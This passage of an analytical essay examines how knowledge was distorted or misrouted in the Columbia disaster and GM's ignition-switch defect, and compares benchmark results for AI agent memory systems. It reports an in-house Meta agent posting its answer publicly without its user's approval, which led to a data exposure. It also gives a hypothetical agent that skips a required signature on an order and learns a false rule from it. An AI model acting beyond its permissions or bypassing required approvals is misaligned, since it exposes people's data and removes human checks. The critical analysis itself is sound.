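Summaries distorted knowledge during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I*, published that August, reprints emails, logs and meeting transcripts that readers can use to trace a damage estimate from the engineers who made it to the managers who relied on it.

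### A formula tested on small pieces

Columbia took off on January 16. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The impact critically damaged the wing's leading edge, according to the Board's findings as reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The shuttle broke up while returning on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

During the flight, nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit. A team of engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deep debris goes into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

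p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S and τ are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had checked the Crater formula in tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece. The formula gives a depth for a piece of any size, with no warning even when the size is far outside the tested range.

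Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have let hot gas burn through the wing. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of the holes in the tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. They therefore assumed that the foam had not broken through to the metal.

But Crater had been shown to overestimate damage only from small pieces, and nobody knew whether it would do the same for a large one. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this piece. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from California to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

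The team had even less evidence about the wing's leading edge, the part that later failed. It was made of a different material, and the team used a similar formula that engineers had tested with ice. This formula predicted that debris would get through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam would not get through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge.

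### From the briefing to the minutes

At 7:00 a.m. on January 24, the engineers presented their results to Don McCormack, who managed the room that handled engineering problems during the flight. So many colleagues came that some had to stand in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that the pieces used to test Crater had been hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

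Their slides were less clear, and the Board concluded that poor construction had played down key assumptions and uncertainties. The heading of the best-known slide presented the test data as a sign of conservatism. The very bottom of the slide compared the volume of the foam, which the team estimated at the time to be 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches used in the tests.

An hour later, McCormack summarized the briefing aloud for the managers in charge of the flight, without showing the slides. Linda Ham chaired the meeting.

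| Step on January 24 | Conclusion passed on | Doubts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 a.m. | The analysis does not show a danger to the flight | Unknown point of impact; foam far larger than the test pieces |
| McCormack's summary, from 8:00 a.m. | No danger "in anything that we've looked at" | "A lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle; one case unfinished |
| Ham's restatement | No burn-through, so at most repairs after landing | None |
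| Log entry, 8:59 a.m. | There "appears to be" no danger, but repairs are likely | Only the word "appears" |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam | None |

The engineers had said that a limited analysis did not show a danger, but by the end of the meeting this had become a statement that there was no danger. McCormack did mention uncertainty, but he called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and left out the size of its test pieces and its prediction of a hole deeper than the tiles. According to the Board, nobody at the meeting asked a technical question or requested the analysis.

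Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, noticed part of the distortion and wrote in a January 26 email that Ham had probably got the impression that all the work was finished. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. By then the engineers had completed the last case and again found no danger. The correction fixed the account of what the team had done but did not supply the missing information about Crater.

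### What a better summary could have changed

A more careful summary might not have saved the crew, because the managers had largely made up their minds. On January 21, Ham said there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. The next day, managers canceled a request for military photographs of the wing. On the evening of January 23, before the engineers presented their findings on the damage, a flight director wrote to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

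The engineers had also failed to pass on some of their uncertainty. They agreed that the flight was safe, though most still wanted photographs. They had considered including a slide to request them but dropped it. Crater's limits were a strong argument for taking photographs, because the formula could not be trusted at this size and the obvious alternative was to look at the wing. That argument does not appear in the transcript of the managers' meeting.

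Bad news also reached fewer people than good news at another NASA center, where an engineer simulated landings with two flat tires in case heat had damaged the wheels. The engineer sent the favorable results to a wide group of colleagues but shared the worst scenario only with managers and a few selected engineers.

Some of the uncertainty had disappeared months before the launch. Foam had come off the same part of the tank in October 2002. At the review before the next flight, NASA's safety office put the chance that this would not happen again at 99 percent, although nobody had fixed the cause. The office counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, which excluded three earlier losses. It also treated the left and right sides of the tank as equally likely to lose foam, although only the left side ever had. One loss in 61 flights with two sides each is a rate of 0.8 percent,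 which is probably where the 99 percent came from.

The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA could not have calculated that exact figure in 2002, because two of the losses had gone unnoticed and one was Columbia's own. But anyone who saw how the safety office had chosen its flights could have questioned the 99 percent, which on its own gave no reason for doubt.

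Good records help only if people consult them. NASA kept a database of lessons from past missions. GAO reported in 2002 that NASA program and project managers did not routinely identify, collect or share lessons, and NASA's inspector general found in 2012 that managers rarely consulted the database or added to it. An agent can search thousands of old documents for every question, so it could make much better use of such records if the originals still exist.

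### Summarize when saving, or keep the originals

Agent memory systems differ in when they select important information. Some use a language model to summarize each document as they save it. Others save the original text and select from it only when somebody asks a question.

Summarizing early keeps the store small and the context short, but it discards details before anyone knows which ones people will need. A model might shorten "Crater overestimated damage from pieces of up to 3 cubic inches" to "Crater is conservative". If the system doesn't keep the original, it can't later answer questions about the test pieces.

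Yehia and colleagues compare several systems with their own, Mem++. They describe the treatment of a revised decision roughly as follows.

| System | What it saves | What happens when a decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Short facts that a language model extracts | The model can overwrite or delete the old fact |
| Zep | Extracted facts, each with the period when it applied | Zep ends the old fact's period but keeps the fact |
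| Plain retrieval | Passages of the original text | Both versions stay, with nothing to mark which one applies |
| Mem++ | Whole documents with their dates | Both versions stay, and the answering model chooses between them |

The account of Mem0 and Zep comes from a competitor, and both products may have changed since. If it is right, the three purchasing memos would cause each system a different problem. Mem0 could replace the $5,000 limit with $10,000 in June, so the $5,000 limit would be missing when the September memo withdrew the June change. Zep would still have the $5,000 limit, marked as ended in June, but something would have to recognize that it is back in force.

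Plain retrieval and Mem++ keep the original memos, but the answering model has to compare them again for every question. It also needs all three, and a search may miss one.

Summaries can help when the useful fact is spread over many conversations. On LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants, a system that distills conversations into general knowledge scored 86.7 percent on questions about users' preferences, compared with 47.8 percent for Mem++. People rarely state a preference in one complete sentence, so a summary of many small hints can be more useful than any single original. The result comes from only 30 questions, but some company knowledge is probably scattered in the same way. For example, a customer's dislike of phone calls may become obvious only after reading fifty emails together.

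### Testing memory on an organization's record

OrgMemBench, on which Mem++ had a small lead over ordinary retrieval, tests this choice on 443 documents from an invented organization that revises its decisions over 18 months. It has 73 questions of six kinds. Many answers have several parts, so a grading model checked them against a list of 247 points and gave partial credit. The table shows the scores out of 100 that Yehia and colleagues report when GPT-4.1 mini answers the questions.

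| Subject of the questions (number) | Mem++ | Plain retrieval | Zep | Mem0 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced decisions (15) | 67.7 | 66.1 | 31.4 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| Origin of a decision (15) | 65.9 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 27.5 |
| Dates of validity and of recording (7) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 23.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| The record as it stood on a past date (15) | 83.0 | 40.9 | 76.8 | 25.1 | 33.0 |
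| Chain of reasons behind a decision (15) | 21.5 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 14.4 | 22.7 |
| Contradictions (6) | 47.2 | 75.4 | 43.3 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| All questions (73) | 57.6 | 55.0 | 41.0 | 36.9 | 17.8 |

Mem++ has the best overall score only because of the 15 questions about a past date. On the other 58 questions, plain retrieval averages 58.6 and Mem++ 51.0. Only those 15 questions state a date, and Mem++ uses it to exclude all later documents before it searches. The paper describes no such filter for plain retrieval, but a developer could easily add one. Zep, which stores dates but not whole documents, also did well on those 15 questions. The results support keeping dates and original text, but they don't show that Mem++ is better than plain retrieval with a date filter.

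Mem++'s lead over plain retrieval is also small compared with the noise. With GPT-4o mini, it led by 0.8 points, but scores varied by 4.4 points in one set of runs where the model read the same documents each time. Scores with GPT-4.1 mini were steadier, varying by about half a point.

The full-history score almost certainly doesn't measure how well the model performs after reading the full record. The paper's appendix suggests that the benchmark's limit of 40,000 characters applied to this run too. That is roughly 10,000 tokens, the word pieces that models read, and the full record is about 256,000 tokens, so the model would have seen about 4 percent of it. If the documents were in date order, the model would have seen only the first few weeks, which would explain why it scored zero on questions about replaced decisions.

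The same limit affected Mem++, which retrieved 50 documents per question, although the model could read only about 19. Mem++ reserves the last three places in the list for recent documents, so those documents never reached the model and can't have contributed to Mem++'s score.

No system scored above 22.7 on questions about the reasons behind decisions. The full-history run tied for first on these questions, even though it probably lacked nearly all of the relevant documents. This suggests that the other systems' scores are close to what a model can get from partial credit without finding the chain of reasons. A chain can run through several documents that share few words with the question. For example, a search based on a question about the purchasing limit may miss an old complaint about late repairs that led someone to raise the limit.

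Keeping the original text is therefore necessary for explaining a decision, but far from enough. A stronger answering model may not help much either. Mem++ scored 57.0 overall with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as with GPT-4.1 mini, although the paper doesn't break down the Sonnet score by question type. All of these results come from a test by the developers of one of the systems.

### Old information that nothing openly contradicts

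In OrgMemBench, a changed decision arrives as a new document about the same matter. Often the new information doesn't mention the old. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes for a while.

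The size of Columbia's foam affected the engineers' view of Crater in the same way. It removed the reason for calling the formula conservative in this case, without contradicting the earlier test results.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios of this type and hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total. They asked three questions about each scenario. One was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another contained a false premise, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request, such as one for this week's travel plan, that didn't mention the bicycle or the leg.

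| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The first three rows show models that read the conversations directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that the old information was out of date when asked about it, but it usually went along with questions that assumed the information was still current. Similarly, an agent asked to "prepare this $9,000 order under the $10,000 limit" could do so even if it knew that the limit was out of date.

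Some scenarios are less clear than the broken leg. In one, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion indoors during a spell of dry heat, and the answer counted as correct is that the user has moved away. The user could just as well be on a trip. Experts checked the scenarios, but keeping the old address in such a case is a cautious choice and not necessarily a memory failure.

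Adding a memory system to GPT-4o mini usually didn't help. Mem0 scored 8.3 percent and Zep 6.0 percent, slightly below the 8.7 percent the model scored alone. LightMem did best of the existing systems, with 17.8 percent, and Chao and colleagues looked at where it went wrong. When it saved a new statement, the old one was among the three most closely related memories in 60.5 percent of cases. LightMem classified only 3.3 percent of those old memories as needing an update. It later retrieved the new statement for most questions, but when the question contained a false premise, it still gave a wrong answer 99 percent of the time.

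CUPMem, the researchers' own system, makes this judgment when it saves new information. It looks for old memories that the new information might affect, including ones on other subjects, and keeps each one, marks it as outdated, replaces it or marks the matter as unknown. After a report of a broken leg, for example, it would check memories about travel and sports. When it answers a question, it uses only memories still marked as current for facts about the present.

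This raised the average from 8.7 to 68.0 percent with the same model. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored 37.5 percent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. The researchers designed both the system and the test, so other tests may show a smaller gain.

### Contradictions that systems don't notice

The newest statement isn't always the right one. Suppose an employee who missed the September memo writes in October that the purchasing limit is $10,000. A system that treats every later statement as an update would save the mistake as the new rule.

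*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included such mistakes in a test of six memory systems. The researchers simulated 12 users, each with about 52 conversations and 124 questions. In some cases a fact changed, and in others a later conversation contradicted a permanent fact. A third group involved preferences that apply only under certain conditions, much as a company might exempt emergency repairs from its purchasing limit. The researchers also asked the systems whether the record contained a contradiction.

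| System | Right answer after a real change | Right answer after a false contradiction | Right condition for a preference | Noticed a false contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 24% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 15% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 7% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 21% |

No system detected more than about a quarter of the false contradictions. Memobase often gave the right answer without detecting that the record contradicted itself. That is fine for the person asking, but nobody learns that the record contains an error, and the next question may retrieve the wrong version.

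LangMem was the best at following real changes and among the worst at resisting false ones. Mem0 did poorly at both, even though it overwrites old facts, which should help it follow real changes. For questions about real changes, the right memory was among Mem0's top three results only 20 percent of the time, so it had often either lost the new fact or ranked it too low.

MemOS had the best average, but Zhiyu Li, who helped create the test, is also the first author of the MemOS paper. The low rates of noticing contradictions, which come from about 200 questions, are easier to trust because MemOS did poorly on this too.

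Finding the right memory often wasn't enough. After a real change, LangMem had the relevant memory among its top three results 78 percent of the time but answered only 50 percent of the questions correctly. Stronger models have the same trouble on the public web. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, conflicting pages often misled GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even after the models had found everything they needed. A small calligraphy business reports a similar problem in *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026). In about 91 percent of the agent errors it caught, the agent already had the relevant rule in its context. However, an AI model classified the errors, and the count excludes those that nobody caught.

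### Keeping the original and marking its status

CUPMem's results seem to favor judging information when saving it, while Mem++ does well by judging it later. The two approaches are compatible, since a system can keep every document and also record which ones no longer apply.

Mem++ has an optional step that does this. A language model compares similar documents, marks the older ones as replaced where they conflict, and merges those that repeat each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the step lowered the OrgMemBench score from 57.0 to 55.6, and Yehia and colleagues take this as evidence that processing documents when they are saved adds little.

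But Mem++ doesn't use the marks when it searches, so a replaced document is as likely as before to rank above the current one. As far as the paper describes, the answering model doesn't receive the marks either. The experiment therefore tested whether merging similar documents helps, and gives almost no evidence about whether marking replaced ones would.

A fair test would keep the original text and show the model each document's status next to it. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with outdated guidelines gives some reason to expect a benefit, since two large models used old guidance almost perfectly once they could see when it had stopped applying. The June memo's status would be one line with the September date and a link to the memo that withdrew it. A person or model would still have to write that line accurately.

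## Knowledge sent to the wrong people: GM's ignition switch and Meta's internal agent

An accurate, up-to-date record does no good if the people who need it never see it. In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper reported that the airbags in a crashed Chevrolet Cobalt had failed, apparently because the ignition switch was in the wrong position. The Cobalt's maker, General Motors (GM), had the report in its files that year, but its airbag investigators didn't know about it. GM recalled the Cobalt in February 2014.

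Two detailed accounts explain the delay. The first is a 2014 report by Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The second is a statement of facts, included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that GM admitted to when it settled a criminal case a year later. Valukas's firm also represented GM in that settlement, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". The admitted facts are stronger evidence than the report because many of them damage GM.

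### A switch that turned too easily

GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton centimeters to move the key from "Run" to "Accessory". Early versions of the switch fell short of this in tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge, who wrote of being "tired of the switch from hell", approved it anyway. GM put it in the Saturn Ion from 2002, the Cobalt from 2004 and several other models.

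A driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes. The airbags also lost power, so they could fail to inflate in a crash. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in such crashes, while DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reports 124 deaths linked to the defect.

### Stalling as an inconvenience

GM's engineers knew by 2004 that the cars could stall on the road. They opened an inquiry that November and closed it in March 2005 without changing anything, because no remedy was "an acceptable business case". GM also turned down a better key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

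Valukas explained this under oath at a 2014 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). GM treated stalling as a customer convenience issue, so its committees compared the price of each remedy with the benefit. The law required GM to report a safety defect to its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days.

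The engineers chose the wrong category partly because they didn't realize that the airbags would fail. Some other GM employees had understood by 2001 that turning the switch off disabled the airbags. According to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, one of the committees included engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that somebody would notice when a problem in one part affected another. Both "Best Solutions" presented to this committee in March 2005 left the switch unchanged.

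One manager, responsible for the Cobalt's performance, objected that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a remedy at any cost, but lost the argument.

GM later took much the same view in another case. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect on its own. By that standard the ignition switch had been a safety defect all along, but GM did not reopen the question.

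The Center for Auto Safety disputes that GM misunderstood stalling, and says the Valukas report omitted documents showing that top managers considered it a safety defect. If so, GM called stalling an inconvenience deliberately, not by mistake. GM's admissions are compatible with this reading, because in 2005 its staff were trying to persuade NHTSA that stalling was not always a safety defect. NHTSA agreed with that position.

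### What outsiders worked out

The Wisconsin crash killed two teenagers in October 2006. Trooper Keith Young examined it and found the switch in the Accessory position. According to NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'*, Young also searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts that had switched off while moving. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or switch. In April 2007 a team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion about the crash and cited GM's own bulletin about the switch.

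NHTSA had the trooper's report on file too. Both the agency and GM were responsible for finding such defects, and neither acted on the report. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blames NHTSA for not following up on it and for poor understanding of modern airbag systems.

The table shows how far the knowledge got at each stage.

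| When | Who knew | What they knew | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Some GM employees | The airbags lose power when the switch is off | The engineers who later judged the stalling didn't have this in mind |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers and committees | The key can slip and stall the car | They classed it as an inconvenience |
| 2007 | NHTSA | The trooper's conclusion | Staff did not follow it up |
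| 2007–2009 | A GM engineer who tracked airbag failures | Which Cobalts had crashed without airbags opening | The engineer's task was to keep a list, and product investigators did not pursue it |
| May 2009 | The same engineer, an investigator and GM lawyers | In one crash, the car had recorded its power as off | This was only one of two possible explanations |
| 2011 | GM lawyers | Several crashes involved something odd in the switch | They alerted the investigators, who made little progress for months |
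| Spring 2012 | Engineers, investigators and a lawyer | The switch was the cause | They kept the matter outside the formal recall process |

The 2007 list began after NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures. In Valukas's account, the engineer gathered information for two years while "nothing else was taking place". Someone who saw the list could have believed that GM was dealing with the problem.

Carmakers also had no code for ignition switches when they reported deaths and injuries to the regulator, NHTSA, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. GM therefore listed the faulty part in the Wisconsin crash as "Unknown", although the trooper had named the switch.

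### The part that kept its number

In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version for new cars. GM normally gave a changed part a new number, but the engineer ordered that this one keep the old number. Nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them.

GM's investigators were confused for years because Cobalts from the 2008 model year onward had far fewer airbag failures, even though the records showed the same switch in all of them. After the 2009 crash report, the engineer who kept the list asked the switch engineer whether the part had changed, and the switch engineer said it had not. An investigator asked again in 2012 and got the same answer.

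In May 2012 GM staff measured switches at a salvage yard. Most of those from the 2003 to 2007 model years were too weak, but switches in cars built after some point in 2006 met the specification. The investigators still couldn't explain the difference. In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt showed the switch engineer X-rays in which an old switch and a newer one had different parts inside. The next day the engineer took two switches apart and confirmed this.

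The shared part number may also have spread the problem to newer cars, because a mechanic who ordered the switch by number could not know which version would arrive. NHTSA (2014) records that GM added 823,788 vehicles to the recall because repair shops might have fitted them with defective switches.

### Committees without an owner

NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees". Employees called avoiding responsibility the "GM salute", which a witness described as crossing one's arms and pointing at other people (reprinted in GM Authority, 2014).

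Even a direct question could fail to prompt action. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt. They replied that engineers were looking for a solution, which the lawyer took to mean the legal department had done all it could. Meanwhile, the investigators met at long intervals to discuss remedies. Each group could believe the other was responsible for the next step.

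Only a committee of three vice presidents could order a recall. A suspected defect was supposed to go from the investigators to a weekly review, then to two other committees and then to the vice presidents. GM told NHTSA that in 2012 the average time from entering this formal process to a decision was 13 days. The switch entered the process in November 2013, after about 804 days of formal investigation, and the decision took another 87 days. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that this was partly because nobody told the recall committee about the deaths at first.

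### Misrouting and concealment

Knowledge can fail to reach the people who need it because nobody realizes they need it or because someone keeps it from them, and both happened at GM at different times.

Most of the evidence from before 2012 points to misrouting. The Department of Justice found that the 2005 investigators did not seem to realize the airbags were affected. Valukas concluded that GM learned of the trooper's report only during the 2014 investigation.

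There is one clear exception. In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice that described the problem as a "stall". Later that year it replaced the notice with a bulletin that left the word out, so a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. GM admitted that a senior manager had deliberately omitted the word to avoid NHTSA's attention, knowing that customers would use it. Only about 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin offered.

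The unchanged part number is harder to classify. Valukas told senators that it concealed the change (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014), but GM documented the new switch internally, and other engineers knew about it at the time. The engineer broke with normal practice by keeping the old number, but the admitted facts don't establish why.

The evidence that GM concealed the defect is strong from the spring of 2012 onward. GM admitted that certain staff knew the switch could disable airbags but kept the matter out of the formal recall process until late 2013, because they wanted a remedy and answers to every likely question before telling NHTSA. GM notified the agency in February 2014, about 20 months late. In October 2012 it had given the agency a presentation describing its handling of defects as methodical, and did not mention the ignition switch. Its dealers kept selling used cars with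 the defective switch, and GM certified those cars as safe. Prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect, then put the case on hold when GM agreed to forfeit $900 million.

At the 2014 House hearing, the chairman said Valukas had found no apparent cover-up. That finding is hard to reconcile with what GM later admitted about 2012 and 2013, though it fits most of the earlier years better.

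### Knowing who knows what

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s to explain how couples and groups can remember more than any one member. One partner may know when the car needs servicing while the other knows the relatives' birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. This shared sense of who knows what works like a directory. It fails if people don't update it, don't pass new information to the right person, or don't know whom to ask.

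People build such directories through experience, and an official one can get in the way. In 1991 Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond gave memory tests to dating couples and to pairs of strangers. The couples did better than the strangers when pairs could divide the work as they liked, but worse when the researchers told each person which subjects to remember, perhaps because the instructions clashed with how the couples already divided the work.

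Joan, the hotline worker Ackerman and Halverson observed, was good at her job largely because she had such a directory in her head. GM's engineers lacked an important entry in theirs. They didn't know that stalling was a question for the airbag specialists, so they had no reason to ask them. The failure over the part number was different, because the investigators asked the right person and got a wrong answer.

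### What a search would have found

An agent that could search every file in the company might seem to make the directory unnecessary, because nobody would need to know who had the trooper's report. In 2007, such an agent looking into Cobalts whose airbags hadn't opened would probably have found the report, because it plainly named the car, the airbags and the switch. This is the best argument for giving agents wide access, which might have saved lives in this case.

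In 2012, GM engineers at a salvage yard noticed that the key of an old Cobalt turned too easily, and sent a colleague to buy scales for weighing fish so they could measure the force. One of them then searched for complaints about easily turning keys and found them, along with the 2005 bulletin. By the next day the engineer had reported the probable cause to a superior. The records had been there for years, but the investigators had been looking for an electrical fault.

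Leaving the word "stall" out of the bulletin might also have mattered less. A search for that exact word would miss the bulletin, but a search using embeddings would probably match it to the bulletin's phrase "inadvertent turning off". An agent can also try several phrases.

Categories are harder to get around. If someone had asked an agent for all open safety defects in the Cobalt, a search limited to records labeled as safety defects would have left out the switch. A search for ignition problems in the reports to NHTSA could have missed the Wisconsin crash, because its report listed the part as "Unknown". In both cases the agent would return a list with no sign that anything was missing.

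The part number is the hardest test because the official record was wrong. If an investigator had asked an agent in 2012 whether the Cobalt's switch had changed between 2005 and 2008, the agent would have looked up the part, found the same number throughout and probably answered no. The responsible engineer would have given the agent the same answer if it had checked.

A March 2007 entry in the log of another inquiry, about the Ion, correctly recorded that the engineer had increased the force needed to turn the switch. A thorough agent might have found this entry, but it would then have had to believe one line in an unrelated log over both the parts database and the engineer. An agent that ranks sources by official status would have trusted the wrong ones.

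The measurements from the salvage yard could have settled whether the part number was reliable, because switches with the same number should not have clearly different strengths. An agent could have concluded from the differences that the number was unreliable and suggested opening two of the switches. But it would have had to consider that the database might be wrong, and somebody would still have had to take the switches apart.

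Search also can't make people act on what they know. By the middle of 2012, investigators, lawyers and an executive at GM had the right explanation. An agent could have sent them another warning, but no single person would have had to answer it.

### A private answer posted in public

GM's knowledge reached too few people. At Meta, the company that owns Facebook, an agent's answer reached more people than it should have.

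In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, as The Information first reported. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and sensitive company and user data became visible to staff who weren't authorized to see it.

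The data stayed open for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Both statements come from Meta, and neither shows how many people could have opened the data or whether any did.

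Clayton also argued that the agent had only given bad advice, which a human could have done too, and that the employee who followed it should have made other checks. A notice under the post identified it as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this.

This defense is partly right. Engineers often give each other wrong advice on forums, and a system in which one person can expose sensitive data by following it is already fragile. But The Verge points out that a human might have tested the answer before sharing it. The engineer who consulted the agent was the one person in a position to check the answer first, but the agent posted it directly. The engineer might have missed the error too.

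The notice apparently did not help much. Readers could see from it where the advice came from but not what it was based on, and that isn't in the public record either. The agent may have relied on an outdated page, as the tool in the Amazon incident did, misread a current one, or made something up, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

Restricting which files the agent could read might not have prevented the incident. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, notes that the agent needed only a person who trusted it, not special access. Kairinos sells products for this kind of risk, but the point fits the known facts. The employee who followed the advice could change who could see the data, and the agent could influence that employee because it could post.

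A more useful restriction would have let the agent write a draft that only the engineer could publish. Meta could also have used software to check, after any change to access rights, whether people outside the intended group could open the data. That would catch the same mistake whether the advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. Staff can also get access they shouldn't have when a company fails to follow its own rules. After Meta exposed data from a program that tracks employees, its technology chief said the program had not met the standards in its privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

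### Too little circulation and too much

Meta learned about its problem within hours, while GM took seven years to recall the Cobalt after the trooper's report. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the difference is that opening restricted data to the wrong people changes the access settings, which software can detect, while leaving a useful report in the wrong folder produces no such signal. A company that judges its agents by their security incidents will therefore notice when information spreads too far, but may never notice when it fails to reach the people who need it.

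The remedies also conflict. GM's lawyers had crash claims, expert reports and warnings from outside counsel that would have helped the engineers. Opening all legal files to every agent would have made this material easy to find, but would also have exposed medical details and confidential legal advice. The settlement with prosecutors instead required an outside monitor to review how GM shared claims and engineering analyses from lawsuits with the people who decide on recalls.

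Whoever sets access rights for a document has to guess who will need it, usually when the document is new. In 2007 a trooper's report about a fatal crash might have looked like a matter for lawyers, but it became essential to engineers when they tried to explain a pattern of failed airbags.

An agent inherits these guesses. Company search tools commonly leave out files that the user isn't allowed to open, often without notice. Suppose only the finance department can open the September purchasing memo. A buyer's agent finds the March and June memos, relies on the later one, and wrongly answers that the limit is $10,000, even though the access rules worked as intended.

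The search tool could instead report that finance has a newer document on the subject, and name the person to ask. This would give the agent something like Wegner's directory without giving it access to the file. Even knowing that a document exists can reveal too much, for example if it is about closing the factory where the person asking works. For such files, the tool could tell the owner that someone has asked a related question and let the owner decide whether to reply. Finance could simply make the purchasing memo readable to everyone who places orders, since they all have to follow it.

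## Wrong lessons: agents that write their own memory

Barbara Levitt and James March argued in their 1988 article *Organizational Learning* that organizations turn experience into routines. A firm repeats what seemed to work and drops what seemed to fail. The routine preserves the lesson, but usually not the events that led to it.

Learning from experience goes wrong when results depend on luck, or when nobody can tell which action caused them. Levitt and March called the outcome superstitious learning. People feel sure they have learned something, but the link they drew between action and result is false. Suppose a buyer tries a new supplier once, a storm delays the truck, and the department makes a rule against that supplier. The rule then prevents the orders that could have shown it was wrong.

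A firm can also get stuck by becoming good at an inferior method, which Levitt and March called a competency trap. Suppose an order takes ten minutes in an old spreadsheet. A new purchasing system would take five minutes once staff had practiced, but their first orders in it take fifteen. The spreadsheet is faster in every short trial, so staff go back to it and never get the practice they need.

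### From one attempt to a saved rule

An agent that writes its own memory can learn a false rule about the $5,000 purchasing limit as follows:

1. The agent places a $9,000 order without a director's signature.
2. The supplier accepts the order, so the agent judges the attempt a success.
3. The agent saves a lesson that orders of this size don't need a signature.
4. A month later it has to place a $9,500 order, and a search of its memory retrieves the lesson.
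5. It skips the signature again, the supplier accepts, and the memory now holds two successes that seem to support the rule.

The supplier knows nothing about the limit, so its acceptance is no evidence either way, however often it happens.

Even official scoring can count a poor attempt as a success. For *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model review 7,937 web-task attempts that the scoring software had accepted. The model flagged 412 as lucky, and in 345 of those the agent had given no final answer. In many of them the correct answer was "not applicable", and the software accepted a blank reply. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts on which they reached a firm verdict. An agent that learns from such an attempt may conclude that it can stop searching early.

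### Agents copy what they retrieve

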